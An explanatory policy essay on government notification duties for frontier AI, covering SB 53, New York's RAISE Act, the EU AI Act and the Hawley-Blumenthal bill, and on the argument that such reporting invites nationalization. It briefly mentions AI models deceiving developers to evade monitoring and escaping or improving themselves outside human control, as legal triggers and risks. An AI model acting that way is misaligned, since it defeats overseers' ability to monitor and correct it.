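# Notification duties as a route to state control of frontier AI

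## What developers tell governments, and the argument that this invites a takeover

A notification duty is a legal rule, or a company's standing commitment, to tell a government about an AI model's capabilities, tests or accidents. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted such rules since 2024, and a few companies have made similar promises. The usual reason is public safety, because officials cannot prepare for a danger they have not heard about. The takeover argument holds that a government that learns early of a very powerful technology will want it for itself and will take control of it by order, contract or purchase. Notification would then move dangerous power from firms to states without reducing the danger.

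These duties concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines a frontier model as a highly capable model, adaptable to many tasks, whose abilities could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Its examples of such abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, hacking on an unprecedented scale and evading human control through deception. Legislators needed something easier to measure, so the California and New York laws cover models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

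A developer learns of a new capability first because, before release, the model exists only on machines the developer controls. Engineers train it, test it and often use it inside the company before customers can. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that even at this stage a model can have large effects and thieves could steal it. But dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and escape the developer's tests, and users sometimes find after release what the staff missed. Competitors may also learn of a capability before the public does. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about capabilities of concern, though Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a survey of company practice, found it unclear how the agreement works.

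### What the state ends up holding

"Telling the government" about a model can mean anything from giving officials its name to letting them use it. The takeover argument depends on what officials end up with.

The least informative disclosure is notice that a model has crossed a threshold, which would tell an official who wanted to seize something where to look but little else. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, consolidated to July 27, 2026, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the Act's test for high-impact capabilities. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes such capabilities above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American states' figure. The two weeks also start when the developer learns that the model *will* meet the test. Companies plan their computing in advance, so notice can fall due before training has finished,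 which makes it the earliest of the legal disclosures. The Commission receives the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, perhaps with the developer's case for an exemption, and must then publish a list of the models it classes as carrying systemic risk.

Some companies have voluntarily promised threshold notice. The Future of Life Institute quoted a pledge by Anthropic to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the second of the company's graded safety levels. Google DeepMind (2025) made a looser commitment. If a model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company *aims* to share information with appropriate authorities where doing so would help make AI safe. The survey found no such commitment at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind can change their own pledges, and both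 have since revised their policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and Google DeepMind added a new tier of capability levels to its framework in April. The pledges quoted here come from the older versions.

Incident reports contain more, but mostly about things that have already gone wrong. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, lists four "critical safety incidents". Three of them require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that results in death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk coming true. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run or alter it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more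 than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.) The fourth doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behavior shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The report need only give the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

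New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, copies these definitions almost word for word. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets a much shorter deadline but does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires only that developers of the riskiest models report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's Code of Practice, a rulebook that companies may sign as a way of showing compliance, sets specific deadlines.

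| Rule | Recipient | Ordinary deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from establishing, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred | 24 hours, on the same condition as California |
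| EU Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 15 days, depending on severity | 2 days where the incident affects critical infrastructure |

China also has reporting duties, but for a different purpose. The Future of Life Institute described 2023 rules that require providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities. One Chinese developer, Z.ai, said in the survey that it also keeps a 24-hour line to government agencies for risks such as biology and hacking. The content rules show that reporting to the state is not inherently a safety measure, because a state can use it to control whatever it wants.

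The takeover argument starts to become plausible when developers have to report test results. Under SB 53, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York will require the same. These summaries may describe a model that the public does not know exists. Signatories of the European code must submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers the risks they identified, how they tried to reduce them, the model's behavior and any outside evaluations. Officials who read such documents know roughly what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

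Pre-release access goes further, because it lets a government use or test the model before others can. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agreements were voluntary, and no statute set a deadline. A US executive order in June 2026 also addressed such access. Access is meant to free testers from depending on the developer's account, but it also gives the state brief use of the model's capabilities. A tester who can ask a model to find software flaws to see whether it is dangerous could make the same request because an agency wants the flaws.

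Still, neither testing of this kind nor the written disclosures require a company to hand over the model weights. The legal notices go to a European regulator, a state emergency office and a state financial regulator, none of which commands an army or an intelligence service or has an obvious use for a captured model. The takeover argument therefore depends on the recipients sharing the information with other parts of government, which American law allows. California's attorney general or its emergency office may pass incident reports and reports from whistleblowing employees to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and national security. That permission does not mention the quarterly risk summaries, which reveal more than the incident reports. New York's office may send both incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies at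 its discretion, and it may consider the same risks but does not have to.

Two further clauses favor the federal government. Both states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so the emergency office deals with a company's dangerous use of its own model but not with lawful federal use of the same model. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

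The United States briefly had a federal rule that came much closer to what the takeover argument describes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of adversarial safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the regulation became final. Compared with the state laws, the order required companies to report more information, earlier, and directly to the federal executive branch. It also rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that presidents can use to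 direct industry toward defense needs as well as to require information from it.

### The case for notice

The case for notification duties starts from the claim that a firm cannot be trusted to police its own power. The developer decides what to test, what counts as dangerous and whether to stop, and it has a financial reason to continue. In an open letter of June 2024, which the California State Assembly quoted in its analysis of an earlier AI bill, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that they did not believe special forms of corporate governance would fix this. Experience since then has weakened the companies' case. Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the substantially rewritten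 version that the company released in February 2026. California's legislators found that some developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient, and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. Anderljung and colleagues added the practical point that regulators who do not understand an industry tend to regulate the wrong things. The underlying argument is about legitimacy. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, so if a company comes to hold power on the scale its own staff describe, somebody who answers to voters ought at least to know.

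### The takeover argument in four premises

The takeover argument accepts most of that and objects to the last step. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. Notice tells the state something that it would not otherwise know in time.
2. The state has the means to take the technology, or to compel the firm to supply it.
3. The state will prefer acquiring the capability to restraining it.
4. State control is at least as dangerous as private control.

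The argument needs each premise for a different reason. If officials would have found out anyway, a takeover may still come, but the notification duty did not cause it. If they lack the means to take over, they can only regulate in the ordinary way. If they would rather restrain the technology than own it, notification has the effect its supporters hoped for. Someone who rejects only the last premise, that a takeover would be bad, can agree that notification leads to one and recommend notification for that reason.

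The claim about timing applies only to a small set of models, because the same laws make so much public. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. After that, officials can read most of what a confidential notice could have contained, except what the company redacted. Notice can therefore make the difference only for models that are still unreleased or that the company keeps for itself. Those may well include the models that matter most, if companies use their strongest systems internally for months before selling anything like them.

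A company that feared a takeover might not report at all. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, and in New York it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue above $500 million could afford to pay these fines and stay silent. The deterrent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the employees whom SB 53 protects when they take their concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority.

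Governments are attracted to the same capabilities they fear in a rival's hands. A defense official who is told that a new model can break into well-protected networks learns of both a hazard and a weapon. Restraint at home doesn't stop other countries from building the same thing, so an official who argues for restraint has to explain why a rival should have the capability first. Legislators also sometimes consider oversight and ownership together. For example, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal addresses both mandatory federal testing of advanced AI and the question of nationalizing it.

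Some people who worry about AI safety accept the first three premises, or something close to them, but think a takeover might be an improvement. With fewer independent developers, they argue, there would be fewer chances for one of them to release something reckless or use it maliciously. They concede that state control could also put enormous power into bad hands and intensify an arms race. Their disagreement with the critics is almost entirely about the fourth premise.

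### Who makes the argument, and about what

David Sacks, until recently the Trump administration's senior adviser on AI, has stated that fourth premise most dramatically. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported Sacks's June 5, 2026, post responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to give the federal government half-ownership of AI companies. Sacks wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He argued that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should fear a central government AI more, since it would have "even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior." He predicted that such a system would rewrite history, watch Americans on a mass scale and make benefits depend on approved behavior. The country, he warned, might beat China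 but end up with a Chinese-style social credit system. In his account, the danger grows as the government "becomes more deeply involved in AI development" and then takes ownership.

Sacks vividly describes why state control might be bad, but his remarks do not show that notifying governments leads to it. He was attacking a proposal for public ownership that Sanders had made openly, in a bill and a newspaper article, and no confidential report to any agency was involved.

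*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, argued for registration and reporting, but it listed "Enabling abuse of government powers" among the possible unintended consequences. A main aim of regulation, they wrote, is to move power from private actors to governments that answer to the public. However, the power to constrain frontier AI has "real potential for abuse at the hand of narrow political interests", and corrupt or authoritarian regimes could abuse it too. They asked where the authority should sit, what checks it needs and what minimum powers would be enough, but did not answer these questions.

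Their warning supports the fourth premise, and it comes from people who do not want to abolish reporting. But they describe a regulator that blocks or permits models for political reasons, which is different from a state that takes a model and uses it. Their advice on secrecy also addresses a different risk. They wanted regulators to collect only clearly necessary information and show it to few people, to keep it from "adversarial actors". This was meant to protect reports from theft, whereas the takeover argument concerns what the government receiving them might do.

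Much of the public quarrel is about what AI executives say in public, not what they tell governments. Sacks blamed the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, for the appeal of the Sanders bill. He said they had talked up the risks, above all mass unemployment, without explaining the benefits, and that although they had begun to take the predictions back, "the damage to public trust is done". He may be right that such statements make a takeover more likely, but they would do so through voters, as frightened people come to favor public ownership and politicians offer it to them.

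A speech about lost jobs reaches millions of people but doesn't help an official decide which model to take or when. A confidential quarterly risk summary goes to only a handful of officials, and it may identify the model and what it can do. Both states exempt the summary from their public records laws, so it doesn't sway voters. If it led to a takeover, the government would probably act quietly, through a request for access, a contract or perhaps an order, with no public debate beforehand. Outsiders would find this harder to notice and contest than anything in the Sanders bill, and proponents of the takeover argument are right to worry about it. But evidence that alarming speeches produce nationalization bills is not evidence about confidential notice. Taken at face value, Sacks's complaint is a reason for executives to talk differently in public, but not a reason to change the reports to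 Sacramento and Brussels.

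## Forms of state control, and the proposals to nationalize AI companies

Sacks was attacking public ownership, which is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a government might take over an AI company. But a government can get much of what it wants from a frontier model without owning shares in the company, and shares don't always give it a say in decisions. Forms of state control can differ in who holds the model weights, who decides whether to release the model, who profits, and who can refuse.

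### From reading reports to running the project

Visibility is the weakest form of control. The government learns about a model through notices, test results or incident reports, while the firm keeps the weights and makes the decisions. The notification duties in California, New York and Europe fall into this category. Conditional permission adds a veto. The firm still owns and runs the model but needs official approval to release it or to sell it to certain customers.

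With priority use, the government gets access to the model, or the computers that run it, ahead of other customers. It may also want a copy inside its own secure systems. With compelled changes, officials order the firm to add or remove a safeguard, or to train a version of the model for a purpose the firm would not have chosen.

A minority shareholding gives the state part of the profits and, depending on the kind of shares, some votes. Controlling ownership, which is nationalization in the ordinary sense, gives it enough votes to choose the board. The strongest form of state control is a single government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Officials would set the goals, and the companies would work for them as contractors or become part of the project.

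| Form | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Who profits | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The firm | The firm | Its owners | The firm, though it may have to pay a fine |
| Conditional permission | The firm | The firm and the state, each with a veto | Its owners | The state can refuse a release, and the firm can decline to build |
| Priority use | The firm, sometimes with a copy in state systems | The firm for the public, the state for its own use | Its owners, with the state as a customer | The firm, within the limits of the contract or order |
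| Compelled changes | The firm | The firm, but the state decides what the model will do | Its owners | The firm, if a court agrees |
| Minority shareholding | The firm | The firm's board | Its owners, including the state | The board; the state only if its shares carry a veto |
| Controlling ownership | The firm, under a board the state chose | The state's directors | The state and any remaining owners | Staff, by resigning |
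| Government-run AGI project | The state, or contractors under its orders | The state | The state, with fees for contractors | Legislators, by withholding money, and staff, by resigning |

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a Cairo Review essay written after the June 2026 executive order on model access, described the likely American path in stages. The first is visibility and the second is conditional permission. The third is "operational integration", in which classified development work, defense contracts and government-directed computing tie the firm to the state. Formal seizure becomes a serious option only if those arrangements disappoint the government, or after a crisis. The essay concluded that the United States was not close to formal nationalization, but that soft nationalization, in which the state gains more and more say over a private firm's decisions, was already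 under way.

According to the same essay, Beijing can already steer China's AI companies without owning them, through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has little need to seize one. A seizure might also drive away the researchers who make the company valuable.

The rows are only roughly in order, and two cases don't fit well. In the first, a government holds 5% of an AI company in non-voting shares. It can't choose a director, block a release or ask for the weights, and it may learn less about unreleased models than California's emergency office does. In everything except profit, this is weaker than a notification duty. But Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest when it decided whether to limit a release. A delayed model earns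 nothing, so that interest would usually favor release. People who worry about safety have reason to expect such a government to be too lenient with the company, and rival companies might expect it to be too strict with them.

A company that needs official approval for every release is closer to state control than the one with the 5% shareholder, even if the state owns no shares in it. Its owners keep the weights and the profits, and the law treats it as private, but officials decide which of its products reach the public. Formally, their veto lets them block a model but not use it. In a negotiation, however, an official who can delay a product worth billions of dollars can ask for early access or a changed safeguard in return for approval.

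American developers came close to this position in 2026. The June order made pre-release access voluntary, but The Cairo Review cited reports that several AI executives believed the government expected it. In early July, Axios reported that the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

A "golden share" combines the two cases, since it is a tiny holding with special powers, such as a veto over certain decisions. The US government has one in U.S. Steel. The size of a government's stake is therefore a poor guide to its control unless one also knows what rights come with it.

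Writers use "soft nationalization" to mean different things. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer used it for equity stakes and wealth-sharing deals, and used "hard" nationalization for outright government ownership. Others, including The Cairo Review, use "soft nationalization" for control through rules, contracts and access. Thierer's definition includes a dividend for every household, but does not necessarily include a Pentagon veto over a model. The veto matters far more to the takeover argument because it lets the Pentagon decide who can use a dangerous capability.

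### One state project, or many levers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that startups could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave a private company in command of a technology that could decide a war. He did not insist on formal nationalization. The labs and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government, or work for it much as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon, and close allies might take part. His forecast does not depend on a legal duty to notify officials, who act in it because the power of AI has become obvious to everyone.

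In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited the race with China in recommending that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The proposed mechanism was closer to ordinary defense procurement than to the secret, government-run laboratories the name suggests. Leading AI, cloud and data center companies would have received multiyear contracts and top priority for the supplies they needed, and they might well have kept their model weights. Notification plays no part in this proposal either, because the commission wanted the government to fund the capability from the start rather than wait to hear that someone had built it.

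The main objection to such a program is that China would respond. The Cairo Review argued that if Washington treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every link between an American lab and the government as evidence of containment. On that view, both governments would then feel more pressure to tighten ties with their own labs, so a program meant to win the race would intensify it.

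A variant that circulated in 2025 is an allied public-private partnership, in which several friendly governments share control with the companies that build the AI. It appeals because no single president or prime minister could use the resulting AI alone. However, the model weights have to be stored in some country's data centers, and that country's government could take them in a crisis whatever the partners had agreed. Member governments would learn about new capabilities because they were already partners, so notice would result from state involvement rather than lead to it.

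The rival forecast, also from 2024, was that the government would take control piece by piece. Frontier AI had attracted more than $1 trillion of private money. Some of the leading labs were part of large companies such as Google and Meta. Nvidia, which sold about four-fifths of the world's AI chips, was worth $3 trillion. The United States had never nationalized anything like this. Officials would therefore choose from many policy tools, including monitoring, limits on customers, rules for staff, shareholdings and control over computing. They would combine as many as they thought the latest threat required, and fully nationalize companies only as a last resort.

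Critics of this forecast reply that the obstacles are serious only while officials see AI as a normal technology. If a government came to believe that a company was about to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, a fall in Nvidia's share price would not deter it. Defenders answer that formal ownership would add little by then. A government that already controls security, customers and military uses has what it wanted, and can leave ordinary commercial products, such as office software, in private ownership.

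So far the second forecast has been more accurate. The White House gained influence over the timing of releases in 2026 without owning any part of the developers. But this is only weak evidence about the situation Aschenbrenner had in mind, because no government has yet had to respond to a system that its own experts agreed was superintelligent.

In the piecemeal forecast, notice is usually the first lever, and it gives officials the information they need to choose the next one. The Cairo Review listed four events that could push Washington toward operational integration or beyond, and two of them bear directly on the takeover argument. One is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, especially if the lab itself admits that general release would be unsafe. The other is a loss of visibility, in which regulators learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too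 late. The remaining two are military dependence on frontier models and a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough. A takeover could therefore follow a lab's candid report or the discovery that no report had been made.

### Proposals for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, is the most detailed ownership plan. It describes the transfer of company shares to the Treasury as an excise tax. As the American Action Forum pointed out, the company must pay with new shares rather than existing ones. A company with 100 shares outstanding would issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would then hold half of the 200. The existing owners would keep their shares, but their combined stake would fall from 100% to 50%. Each time the company later issued shares, for example to pay its staff, it would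 owe the Treasury a matching number.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would therefore cover chipmakers as well as developers. Companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares and fill as many board seats as those shares allowed. The president would choose its seven members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would have to approve them. The president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to the same party. The directors chosen by the commission would have to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public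 safety, even when these conflicted with the financial interests of the other shareholders.

With exactly half of the shares, the commission could block nearly anything that needs a majority, but it would need at least one private shareholder's support to win a vote. Since private shareholders seldom all vote together, this is controlling ownership in practice. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a Senate candidate's platform, supports the Sanders bill. It would also make public control certain by requiring that the public appoint or elect one more than half of the board members at frontier AI companies.

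Sanders argued for the transfer on the grounds that the public should share in the proceeds of AI, because it rests on humanity's collective knowledge, and that a few rich owners should not decide its future. He also said that Americans need to be able to "slow it down", which makes ownership partly a means of restraint. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimated that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in the country more than $1,000. A 5% payout would total $350 billion, which is enough for that, but it is less clear where the cash would come from. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, pointed out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that AI companies typically pay no dividends. A public fund would have to sell its shares and lose the influence that comes with them,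 or use its power to force a dividend.

The main legal objection is that the bill would take private property without just compensation, which the Constitution forbids. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) endorsed their colleague Ilya Somin's view that the bill would probably be unconstitutional for this reason. Somin thinks calling the transfer a tax would not help. Huddleston and DeHaven also worried that a government with half the votes could restrict what a chatbot says about it, or obtain user conversations it could not otherwise get.

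Revenue triggers the tax in the Sanders bill, so notice of capabilities has no role. The Treasury does not need a confidential report to know that a company such as OpenAI has revenue. The bill would require businesses that buy large amounts of AI services or equipment to tell the tax authorities how much they bought and from whom. These reports would help to find companies that owe the tax, but would not reveal what a model can do. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

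Avi-Yonah bases his own proposal on danger rather than revenue. He thinks the best reason to tax corporations is to regulate them, and he would give the government a golden share in the leading AI firms so that it could control them as it once controlled railways and power companies. In May 2026 the administration said it would take $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum computing companies. Avi-Yonah thinks control was a likelier motive than profit, because quantum computers threaten the encryption that protects the internet. He argues that AI is at least as great a risk to national security, and cites Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company restricted access to because of its ability to break into software. His argument is close to the third premise of the takeover argument, in which a dangerous capability becomes known and the state responds by acquiring control, except that Avi-Yonah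 approves. But he learned of Mythos from the newspapers, so Anthropic's public announcement was enough to support his case without a confidential notice.

President Trump's idea is vaguer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that Trump said on June 5 that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The stated aim was to make the public a partner in the industry's success. Trump's administration had already acquired holdings in about 20 companies, including 9.9% of Intel in August 2025, so the suggestion was credible.

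OpenAI had been encouraging the idea. In early July the Financial Times reported that the company might give the government 5% of its shares, under a plan in which other developers would do the same. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* put the value at about $42.6 billion and described a fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. OpenAI presented the plan as a way for the public to share in the gains from AI. Even with full voting rights, a 5% stake would fall far short of control. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary, and such a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not signaled that they would join.

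The offer became public days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which invites suspicion. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favor with the administration. Sebastian Mallaby raised a similar possibility in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations. On the most suspicious reading, the government examined a model before release, delayed it, and then received an offer of shares, which would look much like what the takeover argument describes.

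As Lichtenberg reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a government stake well before Sanders announced his bill at the start of June, and in April had published a proposal for a public wealth fund. The delay therefore cannot have been the origin of the idea, though it may have made the idea more attractive to OpenAI. If the government did have leverage, it came from its power to delay the release, and a written notice to a regulator without that power would not have created that leverage.

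Free-market critics see little difference between the Trump and Sanders plans. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argued that government participation in profits "inevitably" becomes participation in a company's direction. That is too strong as a general rule, since California's public pension fund and Norway's sovereign wealth fund own large amounts of stock without running the companies. But the federal government, unlike those funds, also regulates American AI developers, buys from them for the military and rules on their mergers. Huddleston and DeHaven argue persuasively that a company so dependent on the government cannot strike an ordinary bargain with it, so even a "voluntary" equity deal may involve some pressure. They expect a regulator to hesitate before enforcing a rule that would reduce the value of the state's own shares, and a president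 to present political demands as good stewardship of the public's investment.

Thierer, at R Street, objects to government co-ownership on competition grounds. He argues that markets reveal which technical approaches work, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose among firms and designs too early. He would instead address the risks through broad taxes or generally applicable regulation. A notification duty can be a general rule of this kind, so one can reject every ownership proposal, as Thierer does, without objecting to notification itself. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's objection is broader, because it counts regulation among the government roles that together erase the distinction between public and private decisions.

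Trump had still not decided by the fall whether to take stakes in AI companies. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 1 that he told TIME magazine, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

Two other proposals would go as far as full state ownership or further, for nearly opposite reasons. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the Sanders behind the bill), would wait for the companies to fail. Schneier and Sanders doubt that frontier AI will ever be profitable, because models lose their value within months and free competitors are close behind. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders would split each one in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional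 oversight, and the data centers would become public utilities with local or regional ownership. They think this would make models more open and end wasteful duplicate training runs.

The trigger in Schneier and Sanders's plan is bankruptcy, which would be public. They also regard leading models as near-commodities that other firms can match within months. If they are right, a government that seized one would gain only a brief advantage. The takeover argument, by contrast, depends on the assumption that a lab may have something nobody else can supply. The obvious political objection to their plan is that a national laboratory is only as democratic as the administration that directs it.

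In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published on November 2, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) called for the state to take the AI companies from their owners immediately and without compensation. Some readers of an earlier version had assumed that Ackerman wanted a bailout, partly because France had paid owners heavily when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that owners who wield "a weapon of mass destruction" should get nothing. To take the companies, Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting order.

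Ackerman's case draws on the companies' own warnings and on public ignorance. Ackerman complains that outsiders can't tell whether the people inside the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. Better disclosure would answer part of that complaint. Some of the evidence is weak. Ackerman claims that Anthropic would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because Anthropic supports a bill that uses that figure as the threshold for blocking a release. But a threshold for one government power does not make harm below it lawful, and California uses the same figure to define the catastrophic risks that companies must assess.

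The deeper problem is that confiscation would hand AI companies' models to the government that runs the "Security State", and Ackerman objects to the companies embedding themselves in it. Ackerman wants the people to win and calls this a question of sovereignty. But the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, so confiscation under it would put the executive branch in charge unless Congress provided otherwise.

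### The bill that joins disclosure to nationalization

Revenue, bankruptcy and public anger drive these ownership plans, and none of the plans depends on a confidential report. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, is different. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on September 29, 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California and New York.

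Developers would have to take part in the program and, on request, supply whatever it needed. Under the bill, this may include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and detailed information about its training and design. Someone with all of that and enough computing power could run or alter the model without the company's help.

This arrangement is hard to place on the scale of control. It looks like visibility because the developer would still own the model and keep the profits, but the government could also obtain a working copy. Today's notification duties do not give it one, and a 50% shareholding would not automatically do so either. If officials used the copy for anything besides testing, that would be appropriation, the taking of private assets for the state's use, even though the company's ownership would not change.

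No one could deploy a covered model without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, so a year of refusal would cost at least $365 million. In California, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For the largest developers, the ban on deployment would matter more than the fine.

The bill stops short of a licensing system. A developer that took part in the program and answered the department's requests could release its model even if the test results were alarming. But the bill sets no deadline for the department to finish, so it could delay a release for a long time if it kept finding further material "necessary".

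It is unclear how early the department could demand information from a developer. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favorable analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the lack of a disclosure requirement before training or internal use as a shortcoming of the bill. The bill doesn't require automatic disclosure at those stages, but the department could plausibly argue that it may request material well before release, because the definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" and the fine applies to refusing a request as well as to unlawful deployment. A company could answer that the bill covers only models that already "were" trained above the threshold and that are meant for commerce, and a court might have to decide.

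The recipient would also be new. Unlike California's emergency office, the Department of Energy could use model weights. It maintains the country's nuclear warheads, owns some of the country's most powerful supercomputers, and employs people with the clearances and skill to use a model. The bill limits requests to what the program needs, but it has no clause on how long the department may keep the weights, whether it may copy them, or which other agencies may use them. General federal law on trade secrets would apply, though it was not written for this purpose.

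One of the program's tasks is to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage the development of superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. This wording is in section 5(b)(8) of S. 2938, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, before the disputes of 2026 made nationalization a popular subject. The Cairo Review essay attributed the same phrase to a recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and read it as a sign of contingency planning. Blackburn's draft presumably took the phrase from S. 2938.

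So one office would receive the weights, test the model and prepare the options for taking over its maker. None of the other proposals ties disclosure to nationalization so directly. The bill's stated purpose is close to the first premise of the takeover argument, that notice gives the state information it would not otherwise have in time. The tests are supposed to provide Congress with empirical data, and within 360 days the department must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight, with updates every year. The plan must include options for "scenarios of imminent concern identified through testing".

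But the bill gives the department no power to nationalize anything. The department could only describe the option, and somebody with the legal authority would have to act on it. The purpose also differs from the one in the takeover argument. Hawley and Blumenthal mention nationalization as a way of preventing or managing superintelligence, and so as a possible form of restraint. MIRI welcomed the clause as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously. However, an official could also "manage" a technology by using it.

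Much would depend on when superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The bill's definition covers AI that can work on its own for long stretches, match people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to do these things. Lichtenberg reported that by June 2026 Anthropic was publicly warning that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. Officials who wanted to start planning could have justified it without interpreting the definition very broadly.

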